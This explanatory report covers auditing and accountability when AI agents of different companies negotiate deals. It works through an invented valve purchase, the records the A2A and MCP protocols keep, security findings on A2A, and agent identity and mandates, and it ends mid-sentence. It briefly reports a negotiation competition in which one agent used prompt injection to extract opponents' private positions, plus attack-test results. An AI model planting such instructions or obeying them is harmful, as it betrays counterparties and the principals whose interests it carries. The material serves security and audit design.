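# Auditing and accountability when AI agents of different organisations deal with each other

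## What does it mean to audit a deal between two companies' agents?

An AI agent is a software system built on a language model that plans and takes actions, such as sending an offer or placing an order, with limited human involvement. Companies have begun to use agents for purchasing and sales. A manufacturer's agent may ask suppliers for prices, bargain over quantity and delivery, and accept an offer, and a supplier's agent may handle the replies instead of a salesperson. If the invoice is then higher than the manufacturer expected, somebody has to audit the deal, which means using the records both companies kept to find out what the agents agreed, whether each had permission to agree to it, and which company should bear the loss.

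An agent's principal is the organisation it acts for. The counterparty is the other organisation in the deal, or that organisation's agent. An exchange is the whole sequence of messages between two agents about one deal, and a commitment is an acceptance or promise that one principal may hold the other to.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes the loop in which agents work. The language model plans a step, the software around it turns the plan into an action such as an email or a payment, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. The software can halt the loop at a checkpoint until a person approves. It can enforce a spending limit at such a checkpoint, or the limit can be just a sentence in the model's instructions, which the model can misread. An auditor needs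 to know which kind of limit the agent had.

### An invented purchase

In this fictitious case, a manufacturer needs 1,000 valves, and its agent may spend up to €50,000 without human approval. A supplier's agent sends two offers.

| | Price per valve | Freight per valve | Total for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A | €48 | included | €48,000 |
| Offer B | €47 | €4 | €51,000 |

The buyer's agent replies "accepted" and names neither offer. Its log contains only the line "offer accepted, within limit". The supplier bills €51,000.

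The invoice raises a number of questions:

- Which offer did the buyer's agent accept? Did it choose Offer A, or did it choose Offer B and leave out the freight, which would make €47,000 and also fall within the limit?
- Does anything in the format of the messages tie the word "accepted" to one of the two offers?
- Could the supplier's agent have found out how much the buyer's agent was free to spend, and should it have checked?
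- What would the buyer's log have to contain for an auditor to decide whether the agent kept to its limit?
- Each company can produce its own log. Why should the other believe it?
- Can the two compare records without the buyer disclosing its limit, or the supplier its lowest acceptable price?
- Did the fault lie with the buyer's agent, with the supplier's agent, or with the people who wrote the instructions for one of them?
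- Does the buyer owe €51,000, €48,000 or nothing?
- Would a person at either company have noticed before the invoice arrived?

### Records, and what an audit does with them

A log is a record that one party keeps of events in its own systems, including messages sent and received, calls to other software, approvals, and the time of each. That party decides what goes into the log and can usually edit it afterwards.

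A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Anyone who runs the same data through the same formula gets the same hash, and changing one character produces a different one. If every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, anyone who edits an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An auditor can use hashes to detect that somebody changed the data, but not to check whether the original entry was true.

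A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the supplier's system signs Offer B, the buyer can later show a third party that the text came from the holder of the supplier's key and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not prove that the key holder had authority to make the offer.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability means that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing means reconstructing what the system did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Nian and colleagues argue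 that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which they divide into five conditions that a system and its records must meet.

A company that hires an excellent auditor after a dispute has begun may still learn little, because an auditor cannot recreate evidence that nobody recorded. In the valve purchase, the policy is the €50,000 rule. The line in the buyer's log gives only the agent's conclusion about whether it had complied, with no offer number or sum, so an auditor cannot check that conclusion.

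Accountability in this sense is narrower than in ordinary speech, where it also implies that somebody pays or faces a penalty, neither of which software can do. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent, and they want an identifiable party to answer for each agent. Their definition of attribution (assigning causal responsibility for an outcome) therefore covers the principals as well as the agents whose actions produced it. If an audit of the valve purchase concluded only that the buyer's agent made a mistake, it would leave open who pays the €3,000 difference. The auditor also has to look at authorisation, which for Reid and colleagues means ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal.

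### Why a second company makes the audit harder

Nian and colleagues illustrate their terms with an agent that reads a company's customer records and emails an outsider information it should have withheld. In this example, one company runs the agent, sets the policy and holds the log. The formal definition in *Auditable Agents* also has the auditor reach a verdict from a single record. A deal between two companies, however, involves two agents, two sets of instructions and two logs, and each log belongs to a company with money at stake.

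The first consequence is what Reid and colleagues call cross-organisational opacity. A company cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of its counterparty's agent. Each company also keeps its logs, identity systems and monitoring within its own organisation, and by default they are not compatible with the other company's. The buyer's auditor can read the instructions the buyer gave its agent, but the auditor's only record of the supplier's agent is the messages it sent.

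That is a real handicap, because one agent's messages can cause the other's conduct. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes a competition that MIT researchers ran between AI negotiators, in which one agent used prompt injection to trick its opponents into revealing their private negotiating positions. It placed text in its messages that the opposing model treated as instructions. If the losing side's log recorded only that agent's own actions, an auditor would see no reason why it gave away its position, and might well blame its owner.

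Some difficulties would remain even if both sides kept full logs. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things in each organisation. Each agent then acts on its own reading, and neither system reports an error. The same could happen with "price" in the valve purchase if one system included freight and the other did not. Companies also have reasons to keep parts of their logs from each other, which makes it hard to join the two records.

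A manager who finds a wrong order between two departments of the same firm can cancel it. But once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation, or has handed over data, its principal cannot reverse the step alone. Reid and colleagues list the remaining options as cooperation from the other side, the dispute procedure in a contract, or the law. These depend on people or legal processes, which are much slower than agents that finish in seconds or minutes. So the audit often starts when the commitment already stands, and the other party may profit from one reading of it, as the supplier does by €3,000 if "accepted" meant Offer B.

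### Three tiers of governance

How much of this an auditor can overcome depends on the rules the two companies share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, sets their permissions and can apply its controls across the whole system. It trusts the agents because it knows where they came from. Its internal auditors can in principle demand every log.

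Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under an agreed framework, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a mediating party such as a marketplace. The framework has a contractual part, covering obligations, liability and disputes, and a technical part, covering message formats, identity systems and monitoring. Reid and colleagues compare this arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because an international body sets common rules. An auditor at this tier can ask for whatever the framework requires members to keep and disclose, and that may vary from almost nothing to a great deal depending on the framework.

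Open environments have no central authority. Agents meet unknown counterparties over public infrastructure and distrust them by default, and each side has to contain and verify every interaction. Some common rules can still arise if enough participants voluntarily adopt the same standards. Otherwise, the auditor has only what each party chose to record and can prove.

A company's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, regardless of how capable they are. The same valve purchase could therefore fall into either of the last two tiers. If the buyer and supplier had signed a framework contract requiring every acceptance to quote an offer number, a reply that said only "accepted" would breach a rule both had agreed to. If they were strangers dealing on the open internet, no such rule would apply.

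### How far deployment has got

Most companies are still at the first tier or at the edge of the second. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups about their use of agents as of mid-2026. They mostly found agents that help a company's own staff, and tightly scoped agents that answer customers or process their documents under strict guardrails. Deliberate coordination between several agents was rare. Because they consulted a selection of firms rather than conducting a survey, their findings indicate the general pattern but not the percentage of companies using each kind of agent.

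Purchasing has gone further, though mainly on the buyer's side. Reid and colleagues report that agents from Pactum, a negotiation software company, already negotiate with suppliers for the retailer Walmart at scale, within preset bounds. The suppliers are still human, but Reid and colleagues regard agents on both sides as a near-term extension of this working system. They describe a similar arrangement in freight, where agents from the company HappyRobot negotiate rates with carriers for operators including DHL and Ryder. The carriers are also largely human for now.

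Vendors and the trade press describe AI agents negotiating at scale, but they tend not to say whether the other party used an agent too. PYMNTS wrote in July 2026 that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale on binding terms, but it did not mention any agents among the suppliers. Pactum (2026) says in a press release that, by its own count, over 50 very large enterprises rely on its agents. NEC (2025), the Japanese technology group, gives more detail about a trial at one of its own companies, in which its system adjusted delivery dates and quantities with suppliers for about 1,300 parts. The system reached 95% of the agreements without procurement staff, in about 80 seconds where people had needed hours or days. NEC says it designed the system to negotiate with other AI systems too, but its account of the trial does not indicate that the suppliers used any. The 95% figure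 also measures only how seldom staff stepped in, not whether anyone could reconstruct a disputed agreement afterwards.

Agents have closed real deals with each other inside a single organisation. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) describes Project Deal, an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which agents for 69 employees bought and sold the employees' belongings in an internal marketplace. The agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and no human intervened in the negotiations. Agents running on a stronger model got better results on several measures, but the employees did not always notice the difference. A principal who cannot tell that a deal went badly has no reason to ask for an audit. One company ran every agent, however, so the experiment did not test deals between companies.

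The largest claim about trade between companies' agents comes from Russia. In June 2026 the state-controlled bank Sber launched GigaNetwork, a platform on which companies' agents find each other, negotiate and draw up documents. CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaNetwork* (2026), which relied on the bank's representatives, reports that the pilots included a purchase of electrical components by the fertiliser producer PhosAgro from the supplier ETM. In November the bank announced a cross-border deal in which PhosAgro's agent bought 100 tonnes of a chemical reagent, for about $323,000, from the Indian company Pharcos, which used an agent from the developer CoRover.ai. TASS's *AI agents of Russia, India made cross-border deal on Sber platform* attributes its whole account to the bank and does not mention whether a person at either company approved the purchase. Осипов (2026), in *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты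 впервые заключили сделку*, a report in the Russian newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty*, calls it Russia's first cross-border deal between two AI agents and says the bank announced it at the AI Journey conference.

GigaNetwork is a clear case of federated governance with a mediator. The bank says that agents carry digital signatures, and that the platform verifies each agent's identity and records key events on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which later changes are detectable. If it works as described, this is more than most companies have. But the bank also promotes the platform, and its word is the only public evidence that the agents did the negotiating.

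The best-documented test with agents on both sides comes from advertising. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the American agency Butler/Till bought advertising space for a brewer in a test that Digiday's *Butler/Till’s first agentic media buying tests cut media and supply chain costs* describes step by step. People wrote the client's brief. The agency's agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude, passed the requirements to the advertising platform PubMatic, whose agent put together a selection of advertising space. Agency staff approved the selection, the agency's agent sent the confirmation, and PubMatic's existing systems handled the rest of the purchase. The two companies reported an 82% cut in supply-chain costs but did not disclose the budget. An outside firm, Jounce, audited the test, but its reported findings concern the quality of the advertising space. Digiday reports no check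 of whether the two companies' records of the deal agreed.

Other tests in the industry are similarly cautious. AdExchanger's *What Does A Beta Test Of A Sell-Side Agent Look Like?* reports that The Weather Company's sales agent answers requests from buyers' agents, and a human validates the availability and price it gives. Magnite (2026), an advertising technology company that ran its first test with another firm's buying agent in December 2025, called the field "extremely early". Outside advertising, too, some developers doubt that agents are ready to commit money. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), which mainly concerns consumer purchases, calls agents that complete transactions "not practical yet", in part because people do not trust them to negotiate binding prices. It proposes letting agents search and discuss while fixed code sets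 the price.

Real purchases with agents on both sides do exist, and in the best-documented case between two companies, Butler/Till's, people approved the selection before the agent confirmed it. The buyer's agent in the valve purchase has more freedom, since it can commit up to €50,000 on its own. The advertising industry has two competing protocols for such exchanges, AdCP and AAMP, and has not settled on either. Rijo (2026), in *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*, reports that the chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform says neither is in use at scale. He also estimates that a custom integration for deals with one type of selling platform takes 250 to 350 days of work, against 50 on a shared standard. Savings of that size give companies a strong reason to adopt common protocols, whether or not those protocols produce the records an auditor would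 need.

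## What do the A2A and MCP protocols record?

A protocol is a set of rules for the form and order of the messages that programs exchange. Outside advertising, companies can use two general-purpose protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). MCP connects an agent to tools and data, such as a stock database or an ordering system. A2A lets one agent give work to another. A company may use both in the same deal. The Linux Foundation, in *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations*, describes MCP as the protocol for a company's internal tools and data, and A2A as the protocol for coordination between organisations.

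In the valve purchase, the buyer's agent might use MCP to check how many valves are in stock, A2A to ask the supplier's agent for a price, and MCP again to enter the order. The supplier's agent would use MCP to read its own price list, and the buyer would not see that step.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it early in 2025, according to *A2ABREAK*, a security analysis of A2A (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as the project's other founding companies. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. Version 1.0 of A2A followed in March 2026, and Google's *A year of open collaboration*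 (2026) describes it as the first stable version, ready for production.

Since August 2026, A2A has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also oversees MCP and is hosted by the Linux Foundation. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations, including direct competitors, support A2A. It also reports production use in supply chains and financial services, but gives no example of a purchase between two companies in either.

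### An A2A exchange, step by step

The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses three capitalised words to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for a good reason, and MAY marks something optional. A company can therefore comply with A2A without keeping a record that the specification only recommends.

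In A2A, the agent that asks for work is the client and the agent that does it is the server. Here the buyer's agent is the client and the supplier's agent is the server.

The client first reads the server's Agent Card, a file that every server must publish. The card gives the agent's name, version, skills and internet address, and explains how to log in. It can also name the organisation behind the agent, but this is optional. A client doesn't need a card, so the server learns who the client is from the login details.

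The buyer's agent then sends a message, which must contain an identifier that the sender creates, a role, and one or more parts. Each part holds text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. The role indicates whether the client or the server sent the message, but does not identify the company. The format has no fields for the time of sending or a signature.

If the supplier's agent replies with another message, the server creates nothing that the buyer can look up later. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a technical reference for one form of the protocol, confirms that programs can send messages but cannot fetch or list them. The supplier's agent can instead open a task, the unit of work in A2A, and give it a unique identifier. A second identifier, for the context, can group several tasks and messages from one conversation.

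An A2A task has a state, such as submitted, working, input required, authorisation required, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. "Completed" means that the agent finished what the client asked for, which may have been only a quotation. A2A has no state for an open or accepted offer. A task holds only its current status, with an optional timestamp. It can include a history of messages, but it has no field for its past states.

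Finally, the server returns its output as an artifact, such as a document or structured data. The Working Group recommends artifacts rather than messages for results, so Offers A and B should both arrive as artifacts. Each artifact has an identifier that is unique within its task, but the server can later send more content under the same identifier, and the format has no field for a hash. A reference to "artifact 2" therefore does not establish what the artifact contained when the reference was made.

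| Object | Main contents | Who holds it | How long | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | Name, skills, address, login method | The server publishes it; the client may save a copy | No rule on old versions | Optional |
| Message | Identifier, role, content | Either side, if it logs the message; the server may also add it to a task's history | No minimum | No field |
| Task | Identifier, current status, history, artifacts | The server | No minimum | No field |
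| Artifact | Identifier, content | The server, as part of the task; the client has the copy it received | No minimum | No field |

### What version 1.0 makes optional or leaves out

The Agent Card is the only one of the four objects that has a standard signature. To sign it, the server's owner removes the signature field and any default values, puts the rest into a fixed order and spacing, and signs the result. The client repeats this preparation before it checks the signature. Otherwise, a valid signature could fail because two programs can write the same card with a different order or spacing, which changes the data being checked.

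Signing a card is optional, and the Working Group recommends but does not require that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. The card may also include the address of the public key. A client that fetches the key from that address can confirm that the key's holder signed the card, but it needs another source to identify the holder.

The Agentic AI Foundation presents signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification". But in *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide that the foundation published two weeks later, Ghumare (2026) writes that a signature protects the card's integrity and does not establish identity, so the client has to decide separately whether to deal with the organisation behind the key. He still considers checking signatures the most useful single security step for a developer, because an unverified card is in effect an address that a stranger chose.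 For an auditor, a saved and signed card can show what the supplier's agent claimed about itself, but it contains no offer or price.

The history of a task may be incomplete, because the server's agent decides which messages to keep in it. The agent may leave out passing remarks and anything the two agents wrote before the task existed, which in a purchase could include the bargaining. The Working Group warns developers that messages "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". A client that loses its connection may miss status updates, and it must not count on finding them in the history later unless the two sides have agreed on this outside the protocol.

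The protocol sets no minimum period for keeping tasks either. One of its standard errors covers tasks that have expired or that the server deleted after completion. A server may also return fewer past messages than the client asks for. Ghumare notes that the software kit many developers start from keeps tasks in the computer's working memory by default, so they disappear when the program restarts. He recommends the kit's database option for anything customers use. If the supplier kept the default, a routine update could erase the only task record of the valve deal, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

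The caller's identity is sent outside the message. The client obtains credentials beforehand, such as an access token, and attaches them to each request, and the server must check them every time. The message does not record this check, so a supplier that saved the task but not its server's access log could produce a message with the role "user" and the word "accepted", but nothing to connect it to the buyer. The required encryption prevents outsiders from reading or changing messages in transit, but it does not give either company a signed copy to show to a third party.

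There is also no standard field to identify which offer is being accepted. The closest substitute is a message's list of related tasks. If the supplier's agent had created one task for each offer, the buyer's agent could have listed the task for Offer A. A finished task takes no further messages, so the acceptance would have to open a new task in the same context. This creates a small risk of two orders for 1,000 valves, because the buyer's agent might get no reply and resend the acceptance, and A2A allows but does not require the server to recognise the repeated identifier.

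The Working Group recommends that agents record security events such as failed logins and provide audit trails for sensitive operations. It does not define sensitive operations or specify what an audit trail should contain or who may see it. However, it also recommends that agents log as little sensitive or personal information as possible and give users a way to request deletion. Both recommendations are sensible for privacy, but a company could cite them to explain why it no longer has a message that its counterparty wants to see.

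### What MCP adds

Lotfi and colleagues describe three kinds of thing that a program called an MCP server can offer an agent. Tools are functions the agent can run, resources are data it can only read, and prompts are reusable templates for its instructions. The company running the agent controls the MCP server, whereas an A2A server is an independent party that deliberately hides its internal workings.

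An agent that calls a tool passes it inputs and gets structured outputs back. If the buyer logged those calls, the log might explain the purchase better than the A2A messages do. For example, if the buyer's agent entered an order for €48,000 in the company's ordering system right after it sent "accepted", that would be good evidence that it had chosen Offer A. An entry of €47,000 would suggest that it had chosen Offer B and left out the freight.

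The supplier cannot see these calls, and the buyer could in principle have written the entry after the invoice arrived. The buyer has the same problem with the supplier's price list. A2A has no standard field that links a task to the tool calls behind it, so even the buyer's own auditor may have to match the two by time. Ghumare reports that builders complain about this. A request can pass from one company's agent to another's and on to several MCP servers, with each layer monitored separately. He advises developers to label their monitoring data with A2A's task and context identifiers from the start.

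According to Lotfi and colleagues, the November 2025 revision of MCP added support for connections in which the server keeps no memory between requests, and by mid-2026 the community was reviewing a version whose whole core works this way. With such a server, a company that wants a connected record of the calls behind one deal has to assemble it in its own logs.

### The valve purchase over A2A

The disputed deal could have run like this:

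1. The buyer's agent reads the supplier's Agent Card and logs in with a token that the supplier issued earlier.
2. It sends a message asking for a price for 1,000 valves.
3. The supplier's agent opens a task, adds Offer A and Offer B as two artifacts, and sets the state to "input required".
4. The buyer's agent sends a message with the task's identifier and the text "accepted".
5. The supplier's agent marks the task as completed, and the supplier bills €51,000.

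Every step complies with version 1.0. Afterwards the two companies could show the following, provided each had kept what it sent and received.

| Question | Buyer's evidence | Supplier's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who was on the other side? | The supplier's card and address | An access log showing the buyer's token |
| What were the offers? | Its copies of the two artifacts | The artifacts stored in the task |
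| Which offer did the buyer accept? | "Accepted", with the task's identifier | The same message |
| When? | Times in its own log | Times in its own log, and perhaps the time of the last status |
| Was the purchase within the limit? | Its own instructions and tool calls | None |

Who bears the €3,000 depends on the third row, where both companies have the same evidence: the buyer's agent accepted something in a task that contained two offers. The agent needed to state which offer it meant. A2A lets a message carry structured data with an offer number and a total, but does not require it. Signing every message would not have helped, because nobody disputes the text.

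Signatures would matter in a different dispute, where the supplier's copy of Offer B included freight of €4 and the buyer's copy did not. If both artifacts were unsigned, nothing in the protocol would show an auditor which was the original.

### What A2ABreak found

Lotfi and colleagues looked for weaknesses that remain when all parties follow every MUST and SHOULD in version 1.0 of the specification and switch on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. Any such weakness comes from the design, so even a careful developer who follows the specification will reproduce it.

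The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to break the specification down into 929 statements, and built from these a map of 37 states that an exchange can be in and 76 permitted moves between them. A model then searched the map for permitted moves that defeat one of the specification's security goals, and a further check tried to refute each result. Of the 16 candidate weaknesses that reached manual review, the researchers confirmed 11, removed one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules prevented them. A single run cost about $41. The map seems to have been essential, because when the researchers gave a Claude model only the specification, it proposed nine weaknesses over two runs and all nine failed review.

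One of the two findings they consider most severe is that each agent in a chain can identify only the agent that called it directly. If the supplier's agent asked a haulage company's agent for the freight price, the haulier's records would name the supplier but not the buyer. An auditor who started at the haulier would have to go from company to company to find out who the quotation was for. The same gap affects permissions, because a request for credentials can come back along the chain without showing which agent needs them. The researchers propose a signed token that names the originator and every agent in between.

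The other concerns contexts, which group tasks together. The protocol requires a server to check that a client may see a given task, but it has no equivalent rule for contexts. A context has no recorded owner, so a second client may be able to add to a conversation that the first one started. This is a security risk, and it also weakens the context as evidence. An auditor cannot assume that everything filed under the valve negotiation came from the buyer, and has to check the credentials behind each message.

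Three smaller gaps in A2A also affect records. Nobody verifies the skills listed on an Agent Card, and a signature confirms only who published the claims. The protocol does not protect the integrity of an artifact that arrives in pieces. It also sets no time limit on a task that is waiting for input. If the supplier's agent had put no expiry date in its offers, the protocol would not show whether they were still open when the buyer's agent accepted.

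The study analysed the specification for A2A version 1.0 and did not test companies' running agents, so it shows what the specification permits but does not show how many companies have closed the gaps themselves. For three of the findings, including the two on identity and contexts, the researchers also built formal models that a computer can check exhaustively. In each model, the failure occurred with A2A's existing protections in place and disappeared once the researchers added the missing rule. They reported the two most severe findings to A2A's maintainers, whose steering committee has replied and is working with them on the specification.

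### Can the protocol leave audit to the companies?

The Working Group deliberately left these matters open. Its principles are to reuse existing standards and to follow established company practice in security, tracing and monitoring, and it treats agents as "standard enterprise applications". Another principle is that agents cooperate without revealing their internal reasoning, plans or tools. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* already included this aim in version 0.2.1.

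Leaving logging to each organisation has advantages. Large companies already have login systems, log stores and rules on how long to keep data. Those rules differ between a bank and a valve manufacturer, and a single log format in the protocol would probably suit neither. Hiding the agents' internals also lets competitors connect their agents without revealing how they set prices. A protocol that required signed messages and years of storage from every member might never have attracted 150 organisations.

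The argument works well for anything a company can do alone. The buyer can save every message and artifact, keep the supplier's card and log its own agent's tool calls. If the supplier does the same, comparing the two sets of records will settle many disputes, much as it does for orders placed by email.

Leaving records to each company works badly where a record is useful only if both sides produce it. The buyer's log system cannot make the supplier sign its offers or keep its task records until the invoice is due. One company also cannot carry the originator's identity through a chain if the next agent drops it. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the rule for their proposed token belongs in the protocol because every participant has to enforce it. The same reasoning seems to apply to an acceptance that names its offer, since the buyer's agent can quote an offer number only if the supplier's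 agent assigns one.

A2A lets companies define extensions, which add fields to messages and artifacts. A server can mark an extension as required on its Agent Card, and must then refuse a request that needs the extension if the client has not declared support for it. A supplier could therefore require every acceptance to include an offer number, a total and a hash of the offer, and the same fields could also hold signed receipts. This suits companies that trade under a common framework, since the framework can name the extension and set a period for keeping tasks. Strangers on the open internet would first have to support the same extension, and version 1.0 includes no extension for this purpose. The roadmap in the Linux Foundation's announcement covers an interoperability specification, registries, testing tools, and best practices for security and deployment. It does not mention signed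 messages or a minimum period for keeping records.

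## How can an agent prove that it may commit its organisation?

If the buyer's agent had quoted an offer number, an auditor could tell what it had accepted, but the supplier still would not know whether the agent had permission to accept anything. To establish that, the supplier needs evidence for three separate claims: that a key belongs to the agent, that the agent belongs to the buyer's organisation, and that the organisation allowed this commitment.

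The easiest claim to prove is that the agent holds a particular key. The agent signs each request, and the supplier checks the signature. But anyone can create a key pair and pose as a manufacturer's purchasing agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) points out that a valid key does not establish which organisation an agent belongs to.

For that, the organisation has to vouch for the key. It can issue a certificate, a signed statement that ties a key to a name, and give its trading partners the means to check it. It can also publish the agent's key at a web address in its own domain. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, which describes an open-source identity system for agents, explains that companies might prefer publishing keys this way because otherwise somebody has to register every agent with every trading partner and exchange a secret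 each time. AGNTCY's system issues signed badges for agents but, as with A2A's signed cards, the company that receives one still has to decide whether to trust the issuer.

The claim about the commitment is a matter of authorisation. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, stress that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a specific request. The evidence here is a mandate, a signed, machine-readable statement of what an agent may agree to or pay for. Somebody also has to compare the actual deal with the mandate, and the person who signed it must have had the right to sign for the company, which no signature can prove. (Whether an unauthorised acceptance binds the company anyway is a question of law.)

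| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The key belongs to the agent | A signature on the request | Which company runs the agent |
| The agent belongs to the organisation | A certificate, or a key in the organisation's own domain | What the agent may buy |
| The organisation allowed the commitment | A mandate from a person entitled to sign, and a check of this deal against it | Whether the mandate was still in force |

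Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably allow all three.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure: a request between two organisations

Nguyen and Husain built a set of checks that an organisation runs in ordinary code outside the agent's language model. They illustrate it with a request from one organisation to another. The two first exchange the public keys of their certificate authorities, the systems that issue certificates to their agents. They share nothing else. The request then goes as follows:

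1. An agent at Organisation 1 signs a request and attaches its certificate.
2. Organisation 2's checkpoint verifies that the signature matches the agent's identifier, which is a hash of its public key.
3. The checkpoint verifies that Organisation 1's authority issued the certificate and that the certificate has not expired. It also confirms that Organisation 2 has not blocked Organisation 1.
4. The checkpoint confirms that Organisation 2's own agent is running its approved model, tools and instructions.
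5. The agent starts work, and the checkpoint compares each of its actions with fixed rules. A request from outside may read Organisation 2's records but never change them.
6. Organisation 2 enters each permitted action in its own signed log.

In one demonstration, Organisation 1 asked Organisation 2 to mark a student as graduated. Without the checks, Organisation 2's agent saved the change. With them, the request passed the identity checks, but the rule against outside changes blocked it.

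The researchers simulated eight organisations and used two of them for the security tests. They tried 14 kinds of attack on agents running on five different models, with five wordings and three repetitions each. A panel of five models judged whether each attack had failed. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% without the checks to 84% with them. The researchers inferred some intermediate values for three of the attacks, but they ran the other 11 at every stage, and for those the share rose from 40% to 80%.

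The checks helped most against the attacks they directly addressed. At first, Organisation 2 stopped 20% of requests from outsiders with no key, and it stopped all of them once it required a signature. The share of certificates from outside the group that were stopped rose from 56% to 100%. The share of attempts to make another organisation change its records that were stopped rose only from 16% to 71%, because the rule applies only when the agent uses one particular function to save data. Prompt injection succeeded about half the time throughout, since none of the checks addresses it. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without (91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible next to a call to a language model.

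These results are good evidence that certificates work for proving who is calling, but much weaker evidence that they work for commitments. The experiment included no spending limit, and its rule against outside changes would stop the valve order from reaching the supplier's order book. A seller would need a rule that allows one kind of change under stated conditions, which the experiment did not test.

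The simulation also ran all eight organisations in one program with a shared log, so no signature crossed a real network. Four of the five judges were among the models under test. The tested models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are several generations old, so the figures measured without checks may not hold for current models. The results for signatures and certificates should carry over better, because those checks do not depend on the model.

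Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package that lets the receiving organisation check which model and instructions the caller's agent is running. The caller's own computer reports this information, so a compromised computer could send a false report. The published results do not come from this package.

### How authority should narrow down a chain

Agents often delegate work to other agents. In the valve purchase, a manager might authorise a coordinating agent, which gives the negotiation to a second agent, which asks a third to arrange freight. A supplier at the end of the chain needs to know whose authority it is relying on.

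*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) is an influential proposal for proving an agent's authority. According to Nguyen and Husain, it extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many website logins, so that a user can give an agent limited, revocable authority with a clear chain of accountability. Such delegation schemes use signed tokens that state what the agent may do and until when. An agent that receives a task can then check what the sender was entitled to delegate.

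Each token in the chain should grant no more authority than the one before it. If the manager allows €50,000 for valves from two named suppliers until Friday, the coordinating agent can pass on €50,000 for one of those suppliers until Thursday. It cannot add a third supplier or extend the deadline. The freight agent might receive €4,000 for haulage only. A verifier follows the chain back to the manager and rejects the request if any token grants more than the previous one.

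AGNTCY does not issue such tokens yet, but it sketches what one could contain for an A2A task. The token would name the person who approved the work, the agent that acts and the agent it acts for. It would also include the task's identifier, the permitted action, the system it applies to and an expiry time. Lotfi and colleagues found that each agent in A2A can identify only its direct caller, and a chain like this would fix that.

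Narrowing the authority at each delegation does not cap total spending. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can branch and merge as well as run in a line. If the coordinating agent lets two negotiating agents spend up to €50,000 each, neither token exceeds the manager's limit, but the two agents can spend €100,000 between them. Somebody has to keep a running total, and a supplier that sees only one branch cannot do it.

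### The mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most detailed published scheme for showing that an agent may buy something. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so all verification must run in ordinary code, and the user must give approval on a "trusted surface", a screen with no language model behind it.

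AP2 has a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate, which covers how it pays. Each comes in an open form that sets limits in advance and a closed form that approves one purchase. If the user is present, the user signs the closed mandates. Otherwise, the user signs open mandates that contain the agent's public key, and the agent later signs closed ones within those limits.

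| Document | Main contents | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The seller's offer | Merchant | Merchant, when the mandate comes back |
| Open checkout mandate | Permitted merchants and items | User | Merchant |
| Open payment mandate | Limits on amount, payee and payment method | User | The payment side |
| Closed checkout mandate | The signed checkout and its hash | User, or agent if the user is absent | Merchant |
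| Closed payment mandate | Amount, payee and the same hash | User, or agent if the user is absent | The payment side |
| Checkout receipt | Whether the merchant accepted the mandate | Merchant | Anyone who examines a dispute |
| Payment receipt | Whether the payment mandate passed | Payment processor | Anyone who examines a dispute |

The payment side consists of the merchant's payment processor, sometimes the card network, and the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment. The shared hash links the mandates to one specific checkout. If the merchant changed the price after the agent signed, the hash of the new checkout would not match the one in the mandates.

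In a dispute, the examiner works through the documents in a fixed order:

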